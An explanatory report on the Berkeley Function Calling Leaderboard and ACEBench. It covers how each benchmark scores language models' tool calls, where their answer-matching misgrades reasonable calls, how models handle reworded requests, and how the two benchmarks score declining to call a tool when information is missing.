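# The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ACEBench: what they measure, and what a high score says about agents on new tasks

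## Function calling and the origin of the two benchmarks

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ACEBench are benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for language models that use software tools. A language model only produces text, so to look up the weather or cancel an order, it must request the right separate program with the right inputs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched BFCL in February 2024. A group from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Huawei first posted ACEBench in January 2025. Both are still in regular use. For example, *Agent-Reflex*, an October 2026 paper on training language models to act as agents, reports results on both.

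### One function call from start to finish

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) defines function calling as a model's ability to invoke external functions, APIs or user-defined tools in response to a user's query. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that one program makes available to others, but both benchmarks often use the term for a single function. "Tool call" means the same as "function call".

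When a user asks what the weather is like in Paris, the developer's application sends the model the question and a schema, or machine-readable description, for each available function. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a public copy of the Berkeley project's code page, includes a typical schema. It gives the function's name (`get_current_weather`), a short description of its purpose, and two parameters, or inputs. The `location` parameter is required and takes text, while `unit` is optional and allows only celsius or fahrenheit. The model receives no other information about the function, so it does not see the code that fetches the temperature.

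The model then emits a function call, a structured request with the function's name and a value for each argument, such as `get_current_weather(location="Paris")`. The application, not the model, runs the function and gets back a small record, say a temperature of 25 and the unit C. In the flow described in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application then sends the model a second request containing the schema, the original question, the model's call and the function's output. The model uses these to tell the user in ordinary words that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

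The model can make several mistakes even in this small exchange. It might call a forecast function listed alongside the right one, request kelvin, which the schema forbids, or give "France" as the city. BFCL catches such errors mostly by abstract syntax tree (AST) matching, which parses the call into a tree and compares the function name and arguments with accepted answers, without running the function. It would also be a mistake to call any function when the user has named no city. The right behaviour then is abstention, which means making no call because information is missing or no available function fits.

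### Turns, steps and agents

The Paris question is a single-turn task because the user sends only one message. If the user asks about Paris and Rome together, the task is still single-turn, and the model can make both calls in parallel because neither depends on the other's result. A task is multi-step when one request takes several calls in a row, and multi-turn when the user sends several messages.

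Real tasks often combine multi-turn and multi-step function calling. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes a BFCL task set in a simulated stock-trading account. In successive messages, the user asks to see a watchlist, remove the first stock on it, buy 100 shares of Apple at the current market price, see the latest order, and cancel that order. To remove the first stock, the model has to use the watchlist from the previous turn. The purchase takes multiple steps, since the model has to look up the price before placing the order. A model can fail this task even if the syntax of every call is correct, for example by canceling the wrong order.

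Whether this makes the model an agent depends on the definition, which people disagree about. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their meaning. He recommends the definition by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, in which a workflow runs language models through patterns that a programmer fixed in advance, while agents are models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The difference is who chooses the next step. In the trading task the user dictates the sequence and the model decides only how to carry out each item, so the task is near the lower edge of agent work. A request to bring the account's risk down by Friday would leave the model far more to decide. This report is about agentic generalisation, the ability to maintain performance at multi-step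 tool use with new tools, in new domains and on new kinds of task.

### BFCL, from single calls to agent tasks

BFCL grew out of Gorilla, a Berkeley project that trains language models to call APIs and released its first model in May 2023. The leaderboard went live on 26 February 2024, one day after the same team released OpenFunctions v2, its own function-calling model. In March, Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the team's model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. This doesn't imply anything improper, but a team that builds a training set and a test in the same months probably bases both on the same idea of what a function call looks like.

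The first version contained single-turn tasks that experts had curated. On 20 August 2024 the team added V2, called "Live", with functions and queries from users and companies. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), a paper on training tool-using models, defines Non-Live tasks as those that researchers curated or generated with language models, and Live tasks as those from real users. According to *BFCL v2*, a page on the benchmark aggregator LLM Stats, V2 has 2,251 items, and one of its purposes is to counter contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data.

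V3 followed a month later, on 21 September 2024, and added multi-turn and multi-step tasks. Its scorer checks both the calls and the state of the simulated systems, such as a trading account. The *BFCL-v3* page in the documentation of EvalScope, an open evaluation toolkit, lists the base tasks and harder variants, including some with a missing parameter, a missing function or a very long context.

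On 17 July 2025 the team announced V4, the "Agentic" version. It added web search tasks that require the model to chain several facts together and recover from errors, memory management tasks, and a test of how sensitive a model is to the format in which it must write its calls. That same day Patil and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, this version has 22 task sets. V4 is still the newest version documented in the 23 March 2026 release of the software package that can be downloaded from Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page.

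Because of this history, BFCL scores can measure different things. A score from spring 2024 covers only single calls, while a V4 average also covers search, memory and long conversations. Researchers also choose among the splits, the subsets that BFCL scores separately. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, for example, focuses on the Live and Non-Live splits and leaves out the multi-turn split.

### ACEBench

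Chen Chen, the first author of *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), did the work as an intern at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. *ACEBench* originally had the subtitle "Who Wins the Match Point in Tool Learning?" Chen and colleagues kept revising the posted paper until November 2025, by which time Shanghai Jiao Tong University had been added to the affiliations. That month the paper came out in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, with the subtitle "A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Tool Usage".

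The benchmark has three types of task, which differ mainly in how the scorer judges them.

| Type | What the model faces | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A question or prewritten dialogue with a known correct call | A call that matches an accepted answer |
| Special | A request that the functions on offer cannot meet as it stands | Naming the problem |
| Agent | A simulated service, with tasks that take several calls | Reaching the correct final state; a second score covers the calls made on the way |

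Normal is the broadest of these. Besides ordinary single-turn and multi-turn requests, it has items that require the model to choose between two very similar functions or fill in arguments from a user's profile, and "Atom" items, which each test one kind of parameter, such as numbers or lists. Special covers requests that lack details, contain values that break the schema's rules, or fit none of the functions. The Agent tasks imitate a phone, a food-delivery platform, a bank and a travel-booking site. A second language model, GPT-4o, serves as a user simulator, playing the user and answering the tested model's questions.

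Chen and colleagues report that ACEBench covers 4,538 APIs in 8 domains and 68 sub-domains, including finance, health and entertainment. It has 2,000 items in parallel English and Chinese versions, or about 1,000 per language. EvalScope's *ACEBench* page lists 1,023 items in its copy: 823 Normal, 150 Special and 50 Agent. The Agent items come closest to agent work but make up only about a twentieth of that copy. Human experts built them by hand, while language models generated the rest.

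### Why each team built a new test

According to Patil and colleagues, no standard test of function calling existed before 2024 because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and hard to gather a varied set of real functions. Running every function would settle whether many calls are valid, but it is slow, and outside services change or go down. Patil and colleagues instead checked the structure of each call, a method they say scales to thousands of functions. For variety, they combined functions curated by experts with functions contributed by users. By mid-2025, the strongest models in their tests did very well on one-off requests but still struggled when they had to remember context, manage a long conversation or decide not to act.

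Chen and colleagues built ACEBench to address what they saw as gaps in BFCL and similar benchmarks. They objected that BFCL's multi-turn dialogues are fixed, so the user's next message is the same whatever the model has just done, unlike in a real conversation. They also criticised earlier tests for not measuring different abilities separately, for ignoring faulty requests or handling them crudely, and for the expense of using a large model to grade answers. τ-bench has a live exchange with a user, but in their view it covers too little, with only two scenarios.

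The complaint about scripted users fits BFCL's V3 tasks, including the trading example. The complaint that BFCL handles faulty requests simplistically is weaker, because V3 had tasks with missing parameters and missing functions four months before ACEBench appeared. Most of ACEBench also consists of fixed question-answer pairs, and only its Agent type uses a simulated user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between their generated data and data from real applications, and that building the Agent scenarios by hand limits the variety of those scenarios.

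### From a score to a claim about agents

Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for the UK government's evaluation software, includes a simplified version of BFCL. Its *BFCL* page presents this version as a check for tool-calling problems before a model goes on to more complex tasks. This modest use is safe because a model that cannot form a call will fail at longer tasks, which makes a low score informative almost by itself.

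Reading a high score as a promise is much more demanding. The claim in question is that a model which scores well will also act well as an agent in settings it has not met, and it rests on four premises:

1. The scoring is right. The benchmark gives credit to correct responses and withholds it from wrong ones.
2. The tasks represent agent work.
3. The model did not train on near-copies of the test.
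4. Gains carry over to other tasks, including tasks unlike the training data.

One ACEBench item shows how scoring can go wrong. The user asks when a total solar eclipse will next be visible from Athens "over the next five years". The expected call, as EvalScope reproduces it, searches from 1 January 2023 to 1 January 2028, but the item's field for the current date is blank. A model that counts five years from any other date makes a sensible call that does not match the expected answer. How often such errors occur matters more than any one case. They would usually lower scores, whereas lenient scoring would raise them.

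Whether the tasks represent agent work is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *Agent-Reflex* notes that a model can score near the maximum on BFCL's Non-Live tasks and still fail the multi-turn ones. Skill at single calls therefore doesn't guarantee skill at longer tasks, so a high average needs to be read alongside the scores on each split.

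Contamination is harder to detect from outside because developers seldom publish their training data. G-REPA's copy of the Berkeley team's roadmap lists contamination metrics among the releases still planned. Contamination can also be subtler than literal copying. Language models wrote most of ACEBench's items and write much of the data used to train tool-using models, so a training set can closely resemble the test without sharing any items with it. A test is in-distribution for a model when it resembles the model's training data and out-of-distribution when it doesn't, so the same split can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another.

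Even a clean, well-scored, representative test shows only how a model does on tasks of that kind, but papers on training methods often generalize to other kinds. *ToolLoop* (2026), which trains a small model on synthetic tool-use data, reports 72.1% on ACEBench against 64.9% for the base model, and concludes that its method transfers beyond the formatting of BFCL. The improvement is real, but the four categories behind it all belong to ACEBench's Normal type, where the model again reads some schemas and produces a matching call. On one of the four, made up of items that depend on a user's profile, every fine-tuned model did worse than the base model.

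*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) has a result that bears more directly on carry-over. Its 4-billion-parameter model improved by 10.5% on BFCL V4's web-search tasks and by 5.16% on its memory tasks, although the added training included no search or memory data. Both kinds of task do come from the same benchmark, however.

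## What counts as a correct call

When a task has a known correct call, both BFCL and ACEBench use AST matching to check the model's answer. This method always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but someone has to list every acceptable answer in advance.

### From text to verdict

The scorer first has to turn the model's output into a function name and a set of arguments. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes the two ways BFCL allows. In prompt mode, the tool descriptions go into the prompt as ordinary text, and the scorer extracts the calls from the reply. In native function-calling mode, descriptions and calls go in dedicated fields, and the software that serves the model translates them. ACEBench's Normal type uses plain text and requires one layout, a list in square brackets with calls such as `ApiName(key1='value1')`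 and nothing else. Chen and colleagues reproduce one reply to a request about the Amazon rainforest, `[user,area_identifier='Amazonrainforest',detailed_report=True]`. It contains both arguments but not the function name, so the matcher has no call to check.

If the output parses, the matcher checks that the function name exactly matches the expected one. By default, EvalScope's copy of BFCL converts underscores in names to dots before scoring, so a name that differs only in this punctuation isn't marked wrong.

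A call fails if it leaves out a required parameter, but optional parameters are less clear-cut. ACEBench's instructions make a parameter optional unless its description states otherwise, though the model must still fill in any that the user mentioned. BFCL's checker can be harsher. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) ran it on five datasets. The checker rejected a call that asked for 50 top players because it left out the page number, even though the schema's description gave 0 as the default page and 0 was the expected value.

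The matcher then checks types. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether the system with ID 2435 is compatible with a new device. The model failed because it passed the ID as the text "2435" instead of the number 2435.

The matcher checks the values only after that, comparing each with a list of accepted answers. BFCL keeps these lists in files separate from the questions, as NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows. ACEBench has a similar pool of candidate answers, and a match with any of them is enough. In one ACEBench item, the user gives a vehicle's device ID as GPS-7524, then corrects it to GPS-7526. A model that used the earlier ID got everything else right but scored 0, the same as a model whose reply was unreadable, because a Normal item scores either 1 or 0.

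### One request, four calls

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) discusses a BFCL item in which the user asks for the humidity in Miami, Florida over the next seven days. The expected function is `weather.humidity_forecast`, and the accepted values for its `location` parameter are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". Suppose four models call that function with the right number of days and differ only in the location.

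| Value of `location` | Matcher's verdict | A person's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Miami, Florida" | Correct | Correct |
| "Orlando" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Miami, FL" | Wrong | Correct |
| "FL" | Correct | Wrong, or at best too vague |

The matcher accepts "FL", which names a whole state, but rejects "Miami, FL", which plainly means the right city, because only "FL" is on the list of accepted values. It has no information about geography, so its accuracy depends on how well whoever wrote the list anticipated correct answers.

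There is still a decent argument for strict scoring. Salesforce's *bfcl audio benchmark*, a version of BFCL with spoken requests, gives the example of a misheard EIN, the number that identifies an employer to the US tax authorities. The transcript looks right to a person, but the call fails because the number is invalid. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point about share orders, where one extra digit turns 150 shares into 1,500. A lenient scorer would reward these damaging calls. But AST matching is only as strict as its answer list, which may have little to do with how strict the function is. A real weather service, for example, would probably have accepted "Miami, FL".

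### BFCL's single-turn splits

BFCL sorts its single-turn tasks by how many functions are available and how many calls the request needs. The counts below come from EvalScope's copy of V4.

| Category | What the model must do | Curated items | Live items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Call the one function on offer | 400 Python, 100 Java, 50 JavaScript | 258 |
| Multiple | Choose one function from several | 200 | 1,053 |
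| Parallel | Call one function several times | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel-multiple | Choose among several functions and make several calls | 200 | 24 |

One parallel task asks for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The model must call the same function three times, in any order. Another 1,124 single-turn items provide no suitable function and test whether the model refrains from making a call.

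Only the curated simple tasks come in three programming languages, and small models do much worse outside Python. *ToLeaP* (2025), an evaluation of tool-using models, reports that ToolACE-8B, a small model fine-tuned for function calling, scored 91% on the Python items, 74% on JavaScript and 65% on Java. Its score for the simple category is the unweighted average of the three, so the 50 JavaScript items count as much as the 400 Python ones. A model's score can therefore drop considerably because of languages its users may never need.

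Live requests vary much more in length than curated ones. In the multiple category, curated requests run from 65 to 229 characters and Live requests from 42 to 4,828. Models also score lower on the Live items. *ToLeaP* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose open model, got 94.5% on curated multiple items and 74.9% on Live ones, while ToolACE-8B fell from 93.5% to 76.5%. The Live score is the better guide to how a model will behave with real users, but it mostly measures a single skill. Nearly four-fifths of the Live items that have a correct call belong to the multiple category, and the two parallel categories have only 40 items between them.

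### ACEBench's Normal type

ACEBench groups its Normal items by what makes them difficult. Each item has three to six candidate functions, most of which take one to three arguments.

Single-turn items need one call or several in parallel. In multi-turn items, the user may revise an earlier request or change the subject. For example, a rice farmer asks about pests and then about maintaining a machine.

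In one similar-API item, a parent asks for help with a baby who has had a visible vein on her nose for five days, cries a lot and is eating less. One candidate function covers the common causes of a visible vein and suggests what to do. The other examines the vein along with other symptoms and advises on seeing a doctor. A model has to read the two short descriptions carefully to tell the functions apart.

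The user profiles in preference items include details such as an email address, a home town and recent orders. Atom items cover five types of parameter: numbers, lists, true-or-false values, nested objects and enums (values from a fixed menu). In one enum item, a technology company wants a website designed, and the model has to pick "Technology" from a menu of four industries.

ACEBench avoids part of the Miami problem by instructing the model to use the user's original text as a parameter's value unless the parameter's description specifies a format. Under that rule, a short list of accepted values can be fair, because there is only one wording to copy. But the item then partly tests whether the model follows a rule specific to the benchmark. A model that expands "FL" to "Florida" loses the point, though the expansion might well help with a real system.

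In Chen and colleagues' original results, which combine the Chinese and English versions, GPT-4o scored 94% on Atom items, 85% on single-turn, 85% on similar APIs, 83% on preference and 77% on multi-turn. It did as well with similar functions as on ordinary single-turn requests, but 8 points worse on multi-turn dialogues.

### Which mistakes models make

Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors on Normal items by type. Wrong values were the most common error in every model family. Unparseable output came next, and wrong functions and wrong types were far less common. The paper's explanation for the wrong values is poor use of context and difficulty with numbers, which fits the GPS example. But a reasonable value that is missing from the answer list also counts as wrong, so the error analysis would look much the same if the lists were too short.

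When a task needs several calls, a model can also make the wrong number of them. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, in 36% and 5.5% of their answers on BFCL's parallel-multiple split.

### Scores near the top

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested nine of the January 2025 BFCL leaderboard's best models on 200 of its single-turn items. The models scored between 90.5% and 97.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored highest. Much smaller models came close on some splits. In *ToLeaP*'s results, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 89.5% on the curated "multiple" split.

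Scores on ACEBench's Normal type are also close together, though a little lower. In Chen and colleagues' original table, the six best models scored between 82% and 88% on the Normal type and between 35% and 67% on the Agent type. The Normal items therefore do little to distinguish strong models.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat, on 2,351 single-turn BFCL items that call for a function, and BFCL's checker passed 84.1% of its answers. This is lower than any of the nine scores from early 2025, but the comparison is loose because more than half of the items are Live. So scores crowd near the top mainly on the curated items. Scores on the Live items are further from 100%, and the question is how much of that gap comes from model error and how much from scoring error.

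### Short lists and wrong answers

Agarwal and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this for BFCL. They wrote a more forgiving checker and used it to rescore GPT-5.3-chat's answers. It accepted 67 calls that BFCL's checker had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's checker had accepted, which raised the model's score from 84.1% to 86.7%. If the new checker is right, nearly one in five of the answers that BFCL marked wrong were correct.

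They trace the false rejections across their five datasets to a few causes. BFCL's checker compares lists in order, so a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" fails if the expected answer lists the same keywords in reverse. It treats "15 June" and "15th June" as different values. It aborts when it meets one of the standard names for a nested object, because it has no entry for that name. In one case, the model's output failed even though it was identical to the expected answer. The function took a list of lists of numbers, and the checker treated the inner lists as alternative answers, so no output could have passed.

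These faults do limited harm on BFCL itself, presumably because the same team wrote the checker and the data, but they are severe on other datasets. On xLAM-60K, a public function-calling dataset from Salesforce, GPT-5.3-chat's answers scored 17.4% with BFCL's checker and 82.3% with the new one. Anyone who uses BFCL's checker to score other tools without adapting it will probably get badly wrong scores.

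The 86.7% figure is also inexact. For longer strings, the new checker falls back on a small language model that scores similarity of meaning, and a similarity threshold can let through a wrong value that resembles the right one. Agarwal and colleagues tested the checker by hand against random entries. It also still relies on BFCL's accepted answers, so both checkers misgrade any item whose accepted answer is plainly wrong.

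Chen and colleagues checked the ACEBench answers automatically, then gave the test to three of the strongest models. Human experts reviewed the items that looked doubtful, initially about a fifth of the data, over three rounds. Items that raised no suspicion were accepted without expert review, so a mistake that the models shared with the answer key could have survived. In October 2025 the team corrected the accepted answers for three items, all of them Atom items, which should be the most clear-cut in the benchmark. Three is a tiny share of the more than 800 Normal items, but other mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

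Other datasets also have items like the solar-eclipse one, where the expected answer depends on a date the model never sees. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed ConFETTI, a set of 506 function-calling items based on human-written conversations. They corrected 71 of the expected calls and clarified 86 of the requests, nearly all because of an ambiguous date. A user who wants to fly on 25 December could mean any year, but the answer key accepted only 2023.

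ACEBench's own results also hint at noise. Its Chinese and English versions have the same distribution of item types, yet strong models do much better in Chinese. On Normal items, GPT-4o got 93% in Chinese and 83% in English, DeepSeek-Chat 93% and 80%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84% and 62%. Stricter or faultier English reference answers seem a more likely cause than Claude being 22 points better at calling functions in Chinese, though Chen and colleagues don't look into it. The score table on the project's code page matches the Chinese results, so a model that scores ten points lower on the English items may be no worse than the models listed there.

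*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts reviewed 200 BFCL V4 verdicts on one model and disagreed with 40 of them, or 20%. The failures it describes in detail come from multi-turn tasks, where the scorer also checks the state of a simulated system. The 20% rate therefore shouldn't be applied to single-turn matching, where Agarwal and colleagues' 73 disputed verdicts out of 2,351 come to about 3%.

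Having a language model judge calls would fix the "Miami, FL" problem, but it isn't clearly better overall. The judge that Agarwal and colleagues tried often passed calls with subtly wrong values. A judge that sees a reference answer does better. In *PluginEval* (2026), three human reviewers checked a sample of such a judge's verdicts and confirmed every missed call and every unneeded call it reported, but only 88% to 93% of the parameter errors.

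Judges can also be unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that relies on a judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, though part of that spread came from the model's own variation. Judges are not independent of AST matching either. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how well language models judge argument values, takes 650 of its cases from calls that failed BFCL's value check and keeps BFCL's labels unchanged. Any error in BFCL's lists of accepted values therefore carries over into the labels used to grade the judges.

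### Reworded requests and similar tools

A model serving new users has to handle differently worded requests and toolkits in which several functions look plausible. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested both. They had a language model reword each of their 200 requests without changing its meaning, and one of them checked 50 of the rewrites and found that all of them met this condition. In a separate test, they kept the original requests and added about three related functions to each item, which raised the average toolkit from 2.7 functions to 5.6.

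| Model | Original | Reworded request | Extra similar functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 88.5% |

Every model scored lower in the reworded column, most by more than ten points, though only the phrasing of the user's request had changed. Taken at face value, this makes it hard to generalise from a leaderboard score.

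Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of the drop comes from the scoring, because 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched values. Many of these were like "Miami, FL", which is how the reworded humidity request names the city. If their range holds for Qwen2.5-72B, other errors account for 1.5 to 4.5 points of its 15-point shortfall, which is close to its 2.5% error rate on the original wording.

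This is probably mostly right, but a wrong value can come from a confused model as well as from an incomplete answer list, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor don't report how many of the mismatched values a person would have accepted. The result also casts some doubt on the original scores. The original requests tend to contain the exact string in the answer list, so a model can pass by copying it. A 97.5% score earned by copying is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

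The losses from extra functions are smaller, between 1% and 8% of the original score, but they are harder to attribute to the matcher. Models picked the wrong function, made two calls where one was needed, or filled in the right function's arguments incorrectly. Asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole league table when a more specific one was available. Whether even this is an error is arguable, since the table contains the answer. Still, scores fell for all nine models, and the test was mild. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor note that an agent fixing software problems on GitHub has about 1,200 tools available. A search step would normally cut these down to a shortlist of similar functions.

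### The required output format

A model can choose the right function and values and still fail because it writes the call in the wrong notation. Most scores mix the ability to choose a call with the ability to format it. BFCL V4 separates them in a part that Gorilla's page lists as "Agentic Format Sensitivity", but reported V4 scores don't always include its results. EvalScope's description of V4 mentions format handling, but none of the 22 splits in its copy is devoted to it.

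Other results suggest the effect is real but varies by model. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor enlarged the toolkits, syntax errors made up about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's failures and a third of o1-mini's, but none of the failures of the four largest open models. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than the cheaper GPT-5.3-chat on their mixed test set (74.6% against 75.6%). They attribute this to long reasoning that sometimes ran into the call and corrupted it.

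In a more extreme case from ACEBench, xLAM-7b-r, a model fine-tuned for function calling, scored 66% on the English similar-API items but exactly 0% on the preference items in both languages. Preference items use a slightly different prompt that includes the user's profile. A score of zero looks more like a systematic formatting failure than many separate misunderstandings, though ACEBench doesn't diagnose the cause.

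Some of these failures come from the software between the model and the scorer, so a low score may not be the model's fault. In native mode, a separate parser has to recognise each model's call format, and the evaluators must choose the right parser. For the EngGPT2 comparison, the evaluators could find no description of the format that the Velvet models use, although the models had reportedly been trained to call tools. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a related check on 100 saved responses to BFCL's simple Python items. A plain extraction program searched the saved text for well-formed calls, without repairing broken ones or consulting the answer key, and recovered correct calls.

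Format hardly matters to a company that builds around a single model, because its developers can use whatever notation the model learned in training. It is more likely to matter for agents that work inside somebody else's framework, where the notation is already fixed. Researchers are also still comparing ways to issue calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tests three of them on 309 BFCL items, with its own scorer that normalises values before comparing them. A score is a safe guide only to settings that use the same notation, parser and matcher.

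## Knowing when not to call: missing parameters, missing functions and impossible requests

A benchmark can check a call against accepted answers only when a correct call exists. When none does, the model should abstain, and the harm from guessing instead depends on what its tools can do. A guess at a city may only waste a weather lookup, but a guess at a stock symbol can spend someone's money on the wrong shares. Patil and colleagues include abstention among the abilities BFCL evaluates, and ACEBench devotes its whole Special type to it, but the two benchmarks give credit for very different behaviour.

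### Four reasons to hold back

| Reason | Example | Useful reply | In BFCL | In ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | A flight to Beijing, with no departure city | Ask for it | Missing-parameter split | Special, "Lose" |
| A value is invalid | A team called "Team@1234", where the schema allows only letters and spaces | Point out the bad value | No split | Special, "Error" |
| No function fits | Restaurants in New York, with only weather and travel functions | Explain the limit | Irrelevance tasks, missing-function split | Special, "Exceed" |
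| No tool is needed | A thank-you message | Answer in words | No split of its own | No category |

The first three examples come from Chen and colleagues, who renamed "Lose" to "Incomplete" and "Exceed" to "Irrelevant" in their November 2025 revision. Neither benchmark tests the last case much. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found that no call is expected in only 3 of the 734 user turns in BFCL's base multi-turn split.

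### BFCL's irrelevance tasks

In BFCL's simplest test of abstention, the model gets a request and some functions, none of them relevant, and passes if it makes no call. According to the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), BFCL treats this as a measure of hallucination and also has a "relevance" category, in which at least one function applies.

The content of the reply doesn't matter. A clear refusal, an answer from memory and an empty list all pass, and so does a model that can't call functions at all. Readers can therefore learn very little from an irrelevance score unless they compare it with the same model's scores on requests that do need a call.

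The relevance category should catch models that never call a function, but it probably had only 18 items, compared with more than 1,100 for irrelevance. *LoopTool* (2025), a paper on training tool-using models, includes a table of BFCL V3 results from June 2025 in which every relevance score is a multiple of one eighteenth. If the set had 18 items, a single item would move the score by 5.6 points, so the ordinary calling splits are a better way to catch these models.

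In the same table, irrelevance scores don't follow the overall ranking. The overall leader, Salesforce's xLAM-2-70b, got 78.9% on irrelevance, and the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family got 64.3%. ToolACE-2-8B, eleventh overall, got 90.1%. GPT-4o got 85.4% with the tool descriptions in the prompt and 81.3% in native function-calling mode.

Models mostly fail these tasks by calling the function closest in topic to the request. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of small fine-tuned models, found this pattern in the failures it sampled, with the model making up any arguments that the request didn't supply. Training a model to decline when a tool was absent didn't fix this, because BFCL always offers a function with a plausible name. On Live items that model declined 66.4% of the time, down from 74.4%. Training on near misses worked better, raising irrelevance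 detection from 75.0% to 89.6%, but this only brought the model back to the level of its base model.

### Withholding something for one turn

BFCL's multi-turn splits are closer to agent work. They contain 200 base conversations and three altered versions of each. One version adds a very long context. In the missing-parameter split, the user's message leaves out a value. In the missing-function split, the message is unchanged, but the tool list lacks the function it needs. In both of these splits, the script supplies the missing value or function on the next turn.

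*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) summarises the BFCL paper's rule: when a turn withholds something the model needs, the model should ask for it or reply in words, without calling a tool. Liu and Han read the scoring code and found that it does not check for this. BFCL scores each turn against a list of reference calls, and the checker skips the withheld turn because its list is empty. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) independently describe the same skip in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*. Kovalenko and Redchych count these as turns that reward asking for information, which is true of the design but not of the scoring.

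BFCL's developers added a test for the turn with missing information on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has that information. This is a defensible choice, since asking for the information doesn't help the user if the model then fails the task. But it means that the missing-parameter split scores only the turns before and after the one where the parameter is missing.

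If the model guesses on the skipped turn, the simulator runs the call, so a wrong order stays in the account and can make a later comparison with the correct state fail. A model that asks a second question to be safe also fails the item. The user's lines are fixed in advance, so the question gets no answer, and the whole conversation fails if the model makes no call on any turn where the reference has one.

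### One share order under both rules

Liu and Han trace one missing-parameter conversation through ten models. It begins like this:

1. The user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 and doesn't name the stock. The reference has no call.
2. The user supplies the symbol AAPL. The reference places the order for Apple shares.
3. Later messages ask for the order's details, cancel it and log out, each with a reference call.

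Tasks in ACEBench's Special type have a single turn, so the benchmark would present only the first message and score only the reply. Its instructions prescribe the form of that reply, which here would be `Missing necessary parameters (symbol) for the api (place_order)`. The last column below applies that rule to what the models did.

| What the model did | BFCL | ACEBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which stock, then placed the order (GPT-5.4) | Pass | Pass only in the prescribed form |
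| Tried to buy a made-up stock, "PROM", which the simulator rejected, then bought Apple (GPT-5.4, told not to ask questions) | Pass | Fail |
| Guessed Apple, then made no call on the next turn (Qwen3.6-27B) | Fail | Fail |
| Asked, then only checked the price and the account (Qwen3.5-9B) | Fail | Pass only in the prescribed form |

The two rash models get opposite results from BFCL, for reasons unrelated to their rashness. The one that invented a stock passed because the simulator rejected the order. The one that guessed correctly had nothing left to do when the user named Apple, so it made no call and failed. A harmless lookup on that turn might have let it pass, since BFCL doesn't penalise extra calls.

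ACEBench's rule catches both guesses, but it can't show whether a model would place the order after getting its answer. The prescribed form is also a poor reply to a person, who would rather read "Which stock?".

### Scores on the withheld splits

*From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces leaderboard figures from 16 December 2025 that show how much lower models score when something they need is withheld. Zhao and colleagues tested newer models themselves.

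| Model | Source | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hao | 81.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | Hao | 74.5% | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hao | 64.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | Hao | 55.5% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hao | 36.5% | 18.0% | 27.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | Zhao | 82.5% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhao | 78.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Zhao | 71.0% | 63.0% | 55.5% |
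| GPT-5.4 | Zhao | 57.0% | 52.0% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhao | 41.5% | 45.5% | 39.5% |

For most models, the missing-parameter split is harder than the missing-function split. Claude Opus 4.5 loses 17 points from its base score when a function is missing and 23 when a parameter is missing. GPT-4o loses 21 and 26.5, which leaves it with about half its base score on missing parameters. Gemini 3 Pro's base scores in the two sources differ by 23 points, so figures from one shouldn't be compared with figures from the other.

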